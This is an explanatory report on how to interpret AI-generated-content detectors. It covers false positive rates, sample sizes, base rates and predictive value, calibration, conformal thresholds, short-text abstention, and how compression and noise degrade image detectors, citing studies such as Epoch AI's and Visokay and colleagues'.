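Any true rate above this bound would produce a clean result less than one time in 20.

| Human texts checked, none flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate (95%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,992 | 0.15% |
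| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human texts, too few to test their strictest cap on false positives. That cap was 0.01 per cent, or about a fifth of one text. At that setting, Pangram and Originality.ai each flagged about one human text, which was enough to put their measured rates at about 0.05 per cent, five times the cap.

In 2026, the Authors Guild, a US organisation for writers, published a small test called *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* after readers accused a winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The Guild ran ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier, through five detectors. Pangram returned 0 per cent AI for every article. Originality.ai never exceeded 1 per cent and Grammarly never exceeded 9 per cent. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5 to 76 per cent, with 66 per cent for an obituary of Joan Didion. Sidekicker.ai's ranged from 71 to 100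 per cent.

These percentages are not error rates, and the Guild itself found it unclear what they measure. If a score above 50 per cent counts as a flag, Pangram, Originality.ai and Grammarly wrongly flagged none of the ten articles. For ten texts, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the error rate (3/n, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 30), so the results are compatible with a detector that wrongly flags one in four such articles. The Guild called Pangram and Originality.ai the most reliable performers, which is a fair description of the ten results, but ten articles are too few to show that this holds more generally. Larger tests do support it for Pangram.

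Sidekicker.ai flagged all ten articles. By the same arithmetic, a detector with a false positive rate of p would do this with probability p¹⁰, which is below 5 per cent unless p is at least 74 per cent. Ten texts are therefore enough to reject a very bad detector, but far too few to approve a good one. ZeroGPT flagged four of the ten, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 74 per cent for its false positive rate. That range is wide, but even its lower end is too high for almost any use.

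All ten articles also came from one organisation and dealt mostly with publishing and copyright, so they are weak evidence of how detectors handle fiction or student essays. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* points out that good results on human text don't show that a tool can catch AI text. For example, a program that returned 0 per cent for everything would have matched Pangram's perfect score.

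### Different kinds of human writing

Epoch AI, a research institute, ran a larger test with the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, by 99 authors, split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 per cent overall, including 10 per cent of the fiction but only about 1 per cent of the blog and scientific passages. A publisher of short stories who relied on the overall rate would underestimate its false accusations by more than half.

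The bound for zero errors in 495 texts is 0.6 per cent, but only if the texts are independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each author and notes that they are not fully independent. If a detector always gave the same result for all five of an author's passages, the test would contain only 99 independent results, and the bound would rise to 3 per cent. The right figure for Pangram and GPTZero lies between the two.

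Jabarian and Imas had found a false positive rate of only 0.25 per cent for Originality.ai on novels, even at a very low threshold. Their excerpts came from pre-2000 novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, whereas Epoch AI used short fiction by published authors. Originality.ai may also have changed between the tests. Whatever the cause, the category "fiction" was too broad for one result to predict the other.

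The choice of AI texts matters just as much for the true positive rate. Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 297 passages from simple prompts, and no detector missed more than two. When Epoch AI gave the same models five passages by one author and had them imitate the style, Pangram missed 10 per cent of the imitations, GPTZero 11 per cent and Originality.ai 18 per cent. For scientific writing, the figures were 25, 24 and 29 per cent.

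A detector's error rates depend partly on what counts as a detection. Pangram and GPTZero can return a "Mixed" verdict, meaning part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this verdict as a miss because a model had written each passage entirely. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10 to 6 per cent. A developer whose trigger responds to "Mixed" verdicts should use the 6 per cent figure, and should count "Mixed" verdicts on human text as false positives.

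### From benchmark texts to real web pages

All these tests used tidy passages that researchers had selected. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on ordinary web pages to estimate how much of the web is AI-generated, which required knowing how many flags were false. The researchers drew 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web scans. They used the 30 scans from before January 2022 as *control crawls*, treating flags on those pages as false positives because language models had written very little of the web by then.

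They used two detectors: Binoculars with its original pair of models, and a free classifier from Pangram's developer, which they call open Pangram. They set each detector's threshold for English to flag 1 per cent of the human texts in a benchmark, then applied it to the control pages.

| Control pages | Number of pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 1,336,683 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
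| English and another language | about 433,000 | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Both groups together | 1,769,938 | about 10.4% | about 3.0% |

A threshold that was supposed to produce one false positive in 100 produced between three and 28 in 100. The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference.

Visokay and colleagues also give a range of 9.0 to 12.9 per cent for open Pangram on "English pages", across sites grouped by how many important sites link to them. This range is higher than the 4.5 per cent apparently because it includes bilingual pages, which the researchers scored with the English detectors. For English-only pages, the same comparison gives 2.5 to 7.9 per cent. Weighting the English-only and bilingual rates by their numbers of pages gives the 10.4 per cent in the table, which falls within the higher range.

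"Bilingual" is also a loose description, because Common Crawl's language label covers the whole page, and a menu or footer in a second language can be enough for a page to count. Open Pangram's false positives clustered on particular sites, which Visokay and colleagues take as a sign that page templates, rather than the writing, set off the detector. A benchmark of clean essays and articles would not reveal this fault. The clustering also means that 1,000 pages from one site provide much less evidence than 1,000 pages from different sites.

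Neither detector did better on every kind of page. On English-only pages, open Pangram wrongly flagged more .com pages than Binoculars (5.2 against 3.0 per cent) but fewer .edu pages (2.2 against 4.9 per cent). Binoculars had the higher error rate on the shortest pages (6.9 against 3.7 per cent) and the lower one on the longest (1.3 against 5.9 per cent). A company that reviews long product pages and a university that reviews short notices could therefore run the same test and reasonably choose different detectors.

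The two detectors' false positives were almost unrelated. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 of the 1.77 million English and bilingual control pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. A rule requiring both flags would have wrongly flagged only 0.3 per cent of pages, but it would also have missed more AI text. On RAID, a benchmark consisting largely of text from 2023-era generators, each detector caught about 72 per cent of the AI texts, while the combined rule would have caught only 58 per cent. Other pairs of detectors may not combine this well, so developers need to measure the overlap in false positives on human text like their own.

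### Contaminated samples and training data

A measured false positive rate is accurate only if the text labelled "human" was written by humans. Suppose a tester labels 1,000 recent student essays as human, but students secretly used AI for 20 of them. A perfect detector would flag those 20 and appear to have a false positive rate of 2 per cent. The easiest precaution is to use text written before AI writing tools were available, as all four of these tests did.

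Visokay and colleagues checked this precaution by running Pangram 4, the developer's commercial product, on 20,100 control pages, including 1,593 that open Pangram had flagged. Pangram 4 flagged two pages, neither of them among the 1,593. If early AI text had caused open Pangram's flags, the stronger product should have flagged at least some of the same pages. The result is also good evidence that Pangram 4 has a low false positive rate, since two flags in 20,100 pages is about 0.01 per cent.

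But testing a detector on old text has two drawbacks. It can't show how the detector treats what people write now, including any habits they have picked up from reading AI text. Old text is also an obvious source of human examples for training, and a detector should do better on pages it was trained to label as human than on new writing. To rely on Pangram 4's low rate, a tester would need to know that the developer had not trained it on the same pages.

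Overlap between a detector's training and test data can have a large effect on its measured error rates. Open Pangram's developer trained it on part of EditLens, a collection of human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts, and the detector was almost perfect on the part held back for testing. When Visokay and colleagues excluded EditLens from their test data, the share of fully AI-generated English text that Open Pangram detected fell from 90 to 73 per cent. The held-back texts were new to the detector, but they came from the same sources and generators as its training data. Test texts should therefore come from different sources and generators, as well as being separate from the training data.

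Commissioning new writing under controlled conditions can avoid both drawbacks. AITDNA, another of the benchmarks in the study, contains 95 texts that recruited authors wrote without AI. Such samples are recent and of known origin, but expensive to produce. Even if a detector flagged none of the 95 texts, the upper bound on its false positive rate would be about 3 per cent.

### Who runs the test

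A vendor knows which texts its detector learned from, chooses the test texts and decides whether to publish the result. Its comparisons can also rest on very little evidence. Pangram's *AI Detector Accuracy Comparison [2026]* gives one rival tool a 100 per cent pass rate on human writing, based on three texts. With zero errors in three texts, the upper bound on the tool's false positive rate is 63 per cent. This result favours a competitor, but a test that small could also have made a good product look bad.

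Outside testers such as Epoch AI and Jabarian and Imas can avoid the conflict of interest but not the problem of unknown training data, and they can't stop a vendor from changing its product after the test. Epoch AI therefore names the exact version of each detector it used. Jabarian and Imas expect their results to go out of date and propose regular public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks, so that users can reset their thresholds. A developer that builds a trigger on a detector would similarly need to stop relying on the old error rates whenever the vendor updates the product, until someone has measured them again.

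## How likely is flagged content to be AI-generated?

Error rates measure how often a detector misclassifies content whose origin is known. Someone acting on a flag needs to know how likely the flagged content is to be AI-generated, which also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all checked items that are AI-generated.

### From error rates to predictive value

Let π be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. Of all the items a detector checks, a share π × TPR are AI-generated and get a flag, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are human-made and get one anyway. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct:

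PPV = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The probability that a flagged item is AI-generated can be calculated with Bayes' rule. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, used where 1 per cent of items are AI-generated. Out of 100,000 items, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI-generated ones and 990 of the 99,000 human-made ones. Only 900 of the 1,890 flags, about 48 per cent, are correct.

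A false positive rate of 1 per cent may be too low. Visokay and colleagues found a rate of 4.5 per cent for open Pangram on old English-only web pages. At that rate, the detector in the example would flag 4,455 human-made items, and only about 17 per cent of its flags would be correct.

The same calculation is quicker with *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A flag multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

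odds after a flag = [π / (1 − π)] × (TPR / FPR)

In the example, odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99. By the same formula, for 19 out of 20 flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio must be at least 19 × 99, or 1,881. With a true positive rate of 90 per cent, that requires a false positive rate below about 0.05 per cent. To establish a rate that low, a tester would need to run the detector on more than 6,000 human texts without a single flag.

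The next table keeps the true positive rate at 90 per cent and shows the share of flags that are correct.

| Base rate | FPR of 4.5% | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| 1% | 17% | 48% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 91% | over 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | over 99% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of human and AI texts, as in the bottom row, where even the worst of these detectors looks trustworthy. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of AI essays and 95 per cent of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-generated, 95 per cent of its flags are correct, but if only 1 per cent are AI-generated, 16 per cent of its flags are correct.

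People find it hard to keep base rates in mind when interpreting test results. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the standard example from breast cancer screening, in which a test catches 80 per cent of cancers and clears 90 per cent of healthy women. Because only 1 per cent of the women have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive do. Physicians often estimate 80 per cent instead. A moderator who reads that a detector "catches 90 per cent of AI text" could easily make the same mistake and assume that a flagged post is 90 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

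Small changes to what counts as a flag can also greatly affect PPV. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates for GPTZero's "AI" label, but counting "Mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts as well raised the rate about tenfold. If the false positive rate in the first example rose from 1 to 10 per cent in this way, PPV would fall from 48 to about 9 per cent, even if the detector then caught every AI-generated item.

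A flag is more likely to be correct when there was already a reason for suspicion. If other evidence suggests that 30 per cent of a batch of posts are AI-generated, about 97 per cent of the same detector's flags will be correct. But the other evidence has to be independent of what the detector measures. A teacher who suspects an essay because it reads too smoothly, and then runs a detector that responds to predictable wording, may have counted the same evidence twice.

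Combining two detectors can strengthen the evidence in the same way if their errors are unrelated. The errors of Binoculars and open Pangram were nearly unrelated on old web pages. Suppose the rates that Visokay and colleagues measured on those pages and on the RAID benchmark held for the same content. At a base rate of 1 per cent, requiring both detectors to flag the content, instead of Binoculars alone, would then raise the PPV from about 20 to about 66 per cent, so about a third of the flags would still be wrong.

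### When is a score a probability?

Many detectors return a percentage, and most people would read "98% AI-generated" as a 98 per cent chance that AI wrote the text. Schnell points out that the figure might instead be a rescaled model score, a percentile in a reference collection or an estimate of how many sentences look AI-written. He also shows that a text can justify a true 100 per cent only if a person could not possibly have written it.

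A detector's score can be treated as a probability only if the detector has good *calibration*, meaning that its scores match the observed share of AI-generated items. For example, about 80 per cent of items that score about 0.8 should be AI-generated. To check this, a tester groups items of known origin into score ranges and plots the share of AI-generated items in each range against the range's average score. On this *reliability diagram*, a perfectly calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores in those ranges overstate the probability that content is AI-generated.

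*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If range b contains n_b of the N items, with an average score of x_b and an AI-generated share of y_b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − x_b|

In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) of detectors they had trained on passages from mathematical papers. Their text-based detector had an ECE of 0.022 on test passages of the same kind and 0.043 on texts from outside sources. Both numbers look small, but the results for the individual score ranges look much worse. In the table, the researchers weighted the data so that half is AI-generated.

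| Score | AI-generated share, similar passages | AI-generated share, outside texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35–0.5 | 48% | 7% |
| 0.5–0.65 | 81% | 11% |
| 0.65–0.8 | 86% | 20% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 60% | 43% |
| 0.95–1 | 99% | 99% |

A score of around 0.7 understated the chance that a mathematical passage was AI-generated and greatly overstated it for the outside texts. The ECE is still small because it weights each range of scores by the number of texts in it, and most texts scored close to 0 or 1. The outside texts with scores between 0.35 and 0.95 can have made up at most about an eighth of the weighted total, or the ECE would have been higher. But a developer who set a trigger at 0.7 would be acting partly on those texts. The image-based detector in *SnapJudge* was better calibrated on the outside texts, although only 35 per cent of those it scored between 0.65 and 0.8 were AI-generated.

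ECE has other weaknesses. A program that gives every item a score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero on a balanced test, though its scores contain no information. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that ECE also depends on how many ranges the tester uses. A low ECE on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on other content. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports values of 0.010 or less for its two detectors on four kinds of text, but all four come from the same benchmark.

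Pooling results across benchmarks can also hide calibration errors. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a detector for alignment failures in AI systems, rather than for AI-generated content. The detector's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 across all benchmarks pooled together, but the median for individual benchmarks was 0.168, because the share of real failures varied between benchmarks and the scores did not adjust to match. An AI-content detector becomes miscalibrated in the same way when someone moves it from a balanced test to a platform where AI content is rare.

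### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on data of which half is AI-generated. In that data, the odds that an item scoring 0.90 is AI-generated are 9 to 1. If the AI-generated share falls to 1 per cent and nothing else changes, the ratio of human-made to AI-generated items becomes 99 times as high at every score. The odds for that item are then 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 per cent.

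For any score s and any two base rates, the correction is

new odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

If 1 per cent of items are AI-generated, an item needs a score of 0.99 on balanced data to have an even chance of being AI-generated, and 0.9995 to have a 95 per cent chance. Few testers have enough data to know whether a score of 0.9995 is accurate. In Huang and colleagues' test, 99.1 per cent of the outside texts in the top score range were AI-generated. If only 1 per cent of all the texts had been AI-generated, that share would have been about 53 per cent.

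The correction assumes that the proportions of the two classes change but the items within each class look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola call this *label shift* in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), and their main example is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. The assumption fits AI text less well than diseases, since a platform's users may write differently from the people in the calibration data and may use other generators. The correction can't fix a score that was already wrong for that kind of content, like the 0.7 in the table.

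It also requires the new base rate, which a developer seldom knows. One way to estimate it starts from the share of items that the detector flags. If that share is q, then

q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lipton and colleagues prove that a more general version of this estimate, which handles any number of classes, approaches the true proportions as the samples grow, even if the scores are badly calibrated. However, the estimate depends on accurate error rates. If a detector with a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 1 per cent flags 1.89 per cent of posts, the estimated base rate is 1 per cent. If the FPR is actually 1.5 per cent, the base rate is only about 0.4 per cent, and with an FPR of 2 per cent the formula gives a negative number. The method works much better when AI content is common. If the detector flags 45.5 per cent of posts, raising the assumed FPR from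 1 to 4.5 per cent lowers the estimate only from 50 to 48 per cent.

The other main method, expectation–maximisation, uses the scores themselves. As *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) describes it, the method starts with an arbitrary base rate, adjusts every score to that rate, takes the average of the adjusted scores as its next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. This requires well-calibrated scores, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) first recalibrates them on held-out labelled data. An automatic correction can still do harm, as in *Just Ask Jev*, where one lowered the detector's F1 (which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are correct) from about 0.71 to between 0.57 and 0.69.

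Both methods need labelled examples that resemble the content being checked, and these may not exist. The admissions study could not measure how many AI-written essays its detectors missed, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. Without such examples, a developer can only try several plausible base rates and see whether the decision changes.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A cap on false positives doesn't depend on the base rate, and a developer can enforce one using only human-made content. The developer collects n human texts that the detector has not seen, scores them, and sets the threshold near the top of those scores. To allow at most a share α of false positives, *conformal prediction* uses the score in position

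k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 texts and a cap of 1 per cent, that is the 990th score, which leaves nine texts above the threshold. Now suppose that a new human text comes from the same source. It is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and the detector flags it only if it takes one of the top ten. The chance of that is 1 per cent, however the scores are distributed and however poor the detector is.

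A stricter cap on the false positive rate requires more human texts. A cap of 1 per cent requires at least 99, and a cap of 0.01 per cent requires 9,999. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in long documents, uses 80,000 human documents in eight formats. It is more cautious than the minimum requires and sets a threshold only where at least 25 false positives are expected, so its lowest caps are about 0.03 per cent overall and 0.25 per cent for a single format.

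The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn, so any one sample can give a false positive rate above the cap. In simulations with a cap of 1 per cent, *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) found that samples of 1,000 texts usually gave actual false positive rates between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. With 100 texts, the range was 0.02 to 3.7 per cent.

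*Neyman–Pearson classification* aims to catch as many AI-generated items as possible while keeping the false positive rate within the cap. A common version requires 95 per cent confidence that the threshold set from the sample meets the cap. For a cap of 1 per cent, the developer then needs at least 299 human texts, and with exactly 299 the threshold is the highest human score. With 1,000 texts, only four may score above the threshold, compared with nine under the conformal rule. The stricter threshold gives human authors a stronger guarantee against false flags, but the detector misses more AI-generated items.

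Both guarantees require the new human texts to be *exchangeable* with the calibration texts, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally probable, as when all the texts are drawn at random from one pool. A benchmark of tidy essays is not exchangeable with ordinary web pages, which is how open Pangram's threshold for 1 per cent false positives could produce 4.5 per cent. In *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) calibrated Binoculars on one dataset and tested it on others. Calibrating on a single type of text (BBC news, paper abstracts or question-forum answers) gave higher false positive rates than calibrating on most of the mixed collections.

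Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee applies to the average false positive rate across human texts and may not hold for a subgroup. Suppose 90 per cent of a platform's human posts come from writers whom the detector flags 0.5 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent from writers whom it flags 5.5 per cent of the time. The overall false positive rate is 1 per cent, which is within the cap. If 1 per cent of the posts in each group are AI-generated and the detector flags 90 per cent of those, about 65 per cent of the flags in the first group are correct, compared with about 14 per cent in the second.

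A developer can protect a known group by calibrating on it separately. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, do this for eight kinds of writing, such as news, finance and legislation. They trained a detector on human texts from before ChatGPT and on AI versions of them. For a new text, the program calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of human texts with a higher score) / (1 + number of human texts)

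The program flags the text if p is no greater than α. The user says what kind of writing the text is, and the program compares it only with human texts of that kind. If the user doesn't know, the program uses the highest of the eight categories' p-values, which protects human authors in every category but makes it miss more AI-generated text.

With a cap of 1 per cent, the measured false positive rate was between 0 and 1.3 per cent in seven categories and 2.7 per cent for news. All the rates are multiples of 1/150, so the news figure is probably four texts out of 150. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.7 to 6.7 per cent, so the true rate could be within the cap or several times higher. Zhou and colleagues prove that their test respects the cap as the number of human texts grows without limit, which doesn't guarantee that it does so with 150.

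The detector was then tested on 2,000 human and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID, an outside dataset. The false positive rate was 0.7 per cent, which was within the cap, although the guarantee didn't extend to outside data. But the true positive rate fell to 45 per cent, from an average of about 92 per cent across the paper's own categories. If 1 per cent of texts were AI-generated, only about 39 per cent of flags would be correct. A guaranteed false positive rate limits how often the detector flags human writing, but doesn't ensure that it catches much AI-generated text or that a given flag is probably right.

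### Short texts and abstention

Texts can also be grouped by length, and many of those that moderators check are short. Janga and Zhan measured how badly a threshold chosen for longer passages fails on shorter ones, and when a detector should give no verdict. They took human text from Wikipedia, AG News and Amazon reviews, all older than today's chatbots, and generated passages on the same topics with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They cut every passage to between 10 and 200 tokens and scored it with Binoculars and two simpler likelihood methods based on GPT-2. One of these, log-likelihood, is the average log-probability of the tokens. They capped the false positive rate at 5 per cent.

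The table first shows the results of applying a threshold set on 200-token passages to shorter ones. It then gives the true positive rates when each length had its own conformal threshold.

| Tokens | FPR, one threshold: Binoculars | FPR, one threshold: log-likelihood | TPR, own threshold: Binoculars | TPR, own threshold: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
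| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

Binoculars flagged nearly a third of the shortest human passages because an average over ten tokens varies much more than an average over 200, just as ten coin tosses more often give 70 per cent heads. More human passages therefore cross a fixed threshold by chance. If the average human score stays the same at every length, the false positive rate at n tokens is

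FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z × √(n / 200))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cutoff that gives the intended rate at 200 tokens. A 1 per cent threshold would then give about 5 per cent at 100 tokens and 12 per cent at 50. For Binoculars with a 5 per cent threshold, the formula predicts 36 per cent at ten tokens, somewhat above the 29.4 per cent that Janga and Zhan measured.

Log-likelihood erred in the opposite direction. Its average score for human text falls sharply in short passages, presumably because GPT-2 has little context for predicting the first few words. This moves human passages away from the threshold, so the detector rarely flags human text but also misses almost all AI-generated text.

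All three detectors had false positive rates between 4.9 and 5.0 per cent at all six text lengths when each length had its own threshold, averaged over 300 random divisions of the documents. A single threshold for texts of 10 to 100 tokens was too coarse, giving Binoculars a false positive rate of 10.6 per cent at 10 tokens and 1.4 per cent at 100.

Separate thresholds fix the false positives, but the detectors remain weak, so Janga and Zhan add a rule for *abstention*, declining to give a verdict when the evidence is poor. For each detector and length, they estimate the true positive rate on a separate set of AI passages. If the upper end of its confidence interval is below a chosen minimum, the program returns "insufficient evidence" for every passage of that length. Because this decision depends on length and not on the passage's score, the false positive guarantee still holds for passages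 that receive a verdict. If the program abstained based on scores, the remaining human passages would no longer be a random sample, and the guarantee might fail.

With a minimum true positive rate of 80 per cent, the program abstained in all 18 combinations of detector and text length. At 50 per cent, it abstained in all but one, Binoculars at 200 tokens. At 30 per cent, it abstained in all but three, which were the three detectors at 200 tokens. The researchers extrapolate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80 per cent of AI text, but this is a rough guess because they tested nothing longer than 200 tokens.

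Setting a separate threshold for each text length did not control the false positive rate for each kind of text. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold had an overall false positive rate of 4.9 per cent, very close to the target, but it flagged 13.2 per cent of human passages from Wikipedia and only 0.8 per cent of those from AG News. The Wikipedia passages were about 16 times as likely to be falsely flagged, even though the guarantee was working as designed.

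These abstention rates may not apply to other detectors, because the study used old scoring models and no commercial product. Pangram and GPTZero did much better on passages under 50 words in Jabarian and Imas's test. But the method applies to any detector that gives a score, and a vendor could use it to state the shortest text on which its product is useful.

Even the combination that passed the 50 per cent minimum would make a poor trigger where AI text is rare. At 200 tokens, Binoculars caught 59 per cent of AI passages with its false positive rate capped at 5 per cent. If 1 per cent of passages were AI-generated, about 11 per cent of its flags would be correct.

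## What do compression and noise do to detectors?

A measured false positive rate holds only if new human-made items resemble the ones in the test. Ordinary handling routinely makes images differ from those in the test. A phone compresses a photo when saving it, a messaging app shrinks it, a social network compresses it again, and then someone takes a screenshot. Each step alters the fine detail that forensic detectors measure, without changing who or what made the picture.

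### How processing removes or imitates a trace

JPEG software divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth gradients to pixel-by-pixel alternation. It then rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of a step size q:

c′ = q × round(c / q)

The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which viewers barely notice, and they grow as the quality setting falls. With the most common settings, the step for the finest brightness pattern is 10 at quality 95, 20 at quality 90 and 99 at quality 50. Light compression can therefore exaggerate a trace left by a generator, even if heavier compression would erase it. For example, a trace with a strength of 12 in that pattern becomes 10 at quality 95, 20 at quality 90 and zero at quality 50.

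The rounding also leaves faint edges between blocks, in a pattern that repeats every eight pixels. A generator that doubles the size of its grid three times can leave a pattern with the same spacing, so a compressed photograph may resemble the generator's output.

Blurring weakens fine patterns much more than coarse ones. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the strength of a pattern that repeats every P pixels by

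exp(−2π²σ² / P²)

With σ = 1, less than 1 per cent of a two-pixel pattern survives, compared with about 73 per cent of an eight-pixel one.

Shrinking an image to half its width and height removes every pattern that repeats in fewer than four of the original pixels. If the software doesn't smooth the image first, those patterns reappear as coarser ones that weren't in the original. Enlarging a genuine photograph can add the kind of trace that detectors use to identify generated images, because the software calculates each new pixel from its neighbours, much as a generator does when it enlarges its grid.

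Noise leaves the trace in place but makes it harder to find. A little noise can also help a generated image pass as a photograph, because every camera sensor adds some noise of its own.

### Compressed fakes that detectors miss

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured these effects with a benchmark called AIGIBench. They retrained 11 published detectors on images from two older generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on 25 sets of images, each half real and half fake. They then repeated the test with three kinds of damage: JPEG compression at quality 50, random noise with a standard deviation of 4 (barely visible if pixel values run from 0 to 255), and shrinking to half size and then enlarging. The detectors apparently kept their usual thresholds.

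The table shows seven of the detectors. The first four columns of figures give the share of fakes caught, and the last two give the share of real images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | TPR, original | TPR, JPEG | TPR, noise | TPR, resized | FPR, original | FPR, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 63.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| AIDE | 67.0% | 1.5% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 11.9% | 1.1% |
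| LaDeDa | 54.9% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 46.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| NPR | 41.9% | 0.2% | 6.2% | 34.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| FreqNet | 66.4% | 1.4% | 48.5% | 63.1% | 34.1% | 0.5% |
| CLIPDetection | 71.5% | 33.0% | 58.7% | 66.6% | 26.7% | 8.9% |
| CNNDetection | 11.6% | 17.2% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 5.7% |

SAFE had the highest overall accuracy on the original images but detected no AI-generated images after JPEG compression. Most of the other detectors labelled nearly every compressed image as real. False positives rose in only four of the 33 combinations of detector and type of damage. The largest rise was in AIDE's false positive rate, which went from 12 to 25 per cent after the images were resized.

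Li and colleagues write that JPEG compression and noise sharply reduced the share of fakes caught by every detector, but in their figures CNNDetection caught slightly more fakes after compression. It also wrongly flagged more real images. Its original training method uses altered copies of images, which may explain the difference.

Lowering the threshold helps only if a detector still tends to score fakes above real images. *Average precision* measures this ranking. It is the share of flagged images that are fake, averaged as the threshold falls, and on a balanced test a useless detector gets about 50 per cent. Compression cut SAFE's average precision from 82.6 to 48.7 per cent, so no threshold would have made it useful. CLIPDetection's fell only from 75.6 to 71.6 per cent, although it caught less than half as many fakes as before. Compression had mostly lowered its scores for all images,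 so a lower threshold for compressed files might recover much of the loss.

A JPEG file contains the step sizes from its last save, so a developer could set a separate threshold for each quality range, much as Janga and Zhan did for each text length. But the file doesn't record earlier saves. A screenshot of a heavily compressed picture, stored in the lossless PNG format, would look like an uncompressed image.

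The way software prepares images for a detector can also cause errors. Many detectors accept only one image size, so a program resizes or crops each image first. When Li and colleagues resized the images for SAFE, it wrongly flagged 36.7 per cent of the real ones. When they cropped them instead, it wrongly flagged 3.2 per cent, and the share of fakes it caught fell only from 66.5 to 63.0 per cent. For CLIPDetection, cropping lowered the share of real images wrongly flagged by less than four percentage points, but it also lowered the share of fakes caught from 71.5 to 56.1 per cent. A published error rate therefore applies only to the detector when images are prepared as they were in the test.

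AIGIBench also includes two sets of fakes from the open internet, one from X, Facebook and Reddit and one from websites for AI art. On the social media set, nine of the 11 detectors caught less than 23 per cent of the fakes. On the art set, ten caught less than 13 per cent. CLIPDetection caught the most on social media, 55.5 per cent, but it also flagged 46.7 per cent of the real images there, so its flags were weak evidence that an image was fake. The fakes in both sets came from unknown generators and had been processed in unknown ways, so the results don't show how much each factor affected detection. Li and colleagues collected the social media fakes by searching for hashtags such as #aiart and #fakephoto, so some of them may not have been made by AI.

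Results were similar for a newer generator, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. *TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 12,095 text-heavy images, such as receipts, tables, posters and screenshots. About half were real, and GPT-Image-2 made the rest. Even before any processing, four of the five specialised detectors caught less than 17 per cent of the fakes. The fifth, NPR, which looks for relationships that upsampling leaves between neighbouring pixels, caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the real images.

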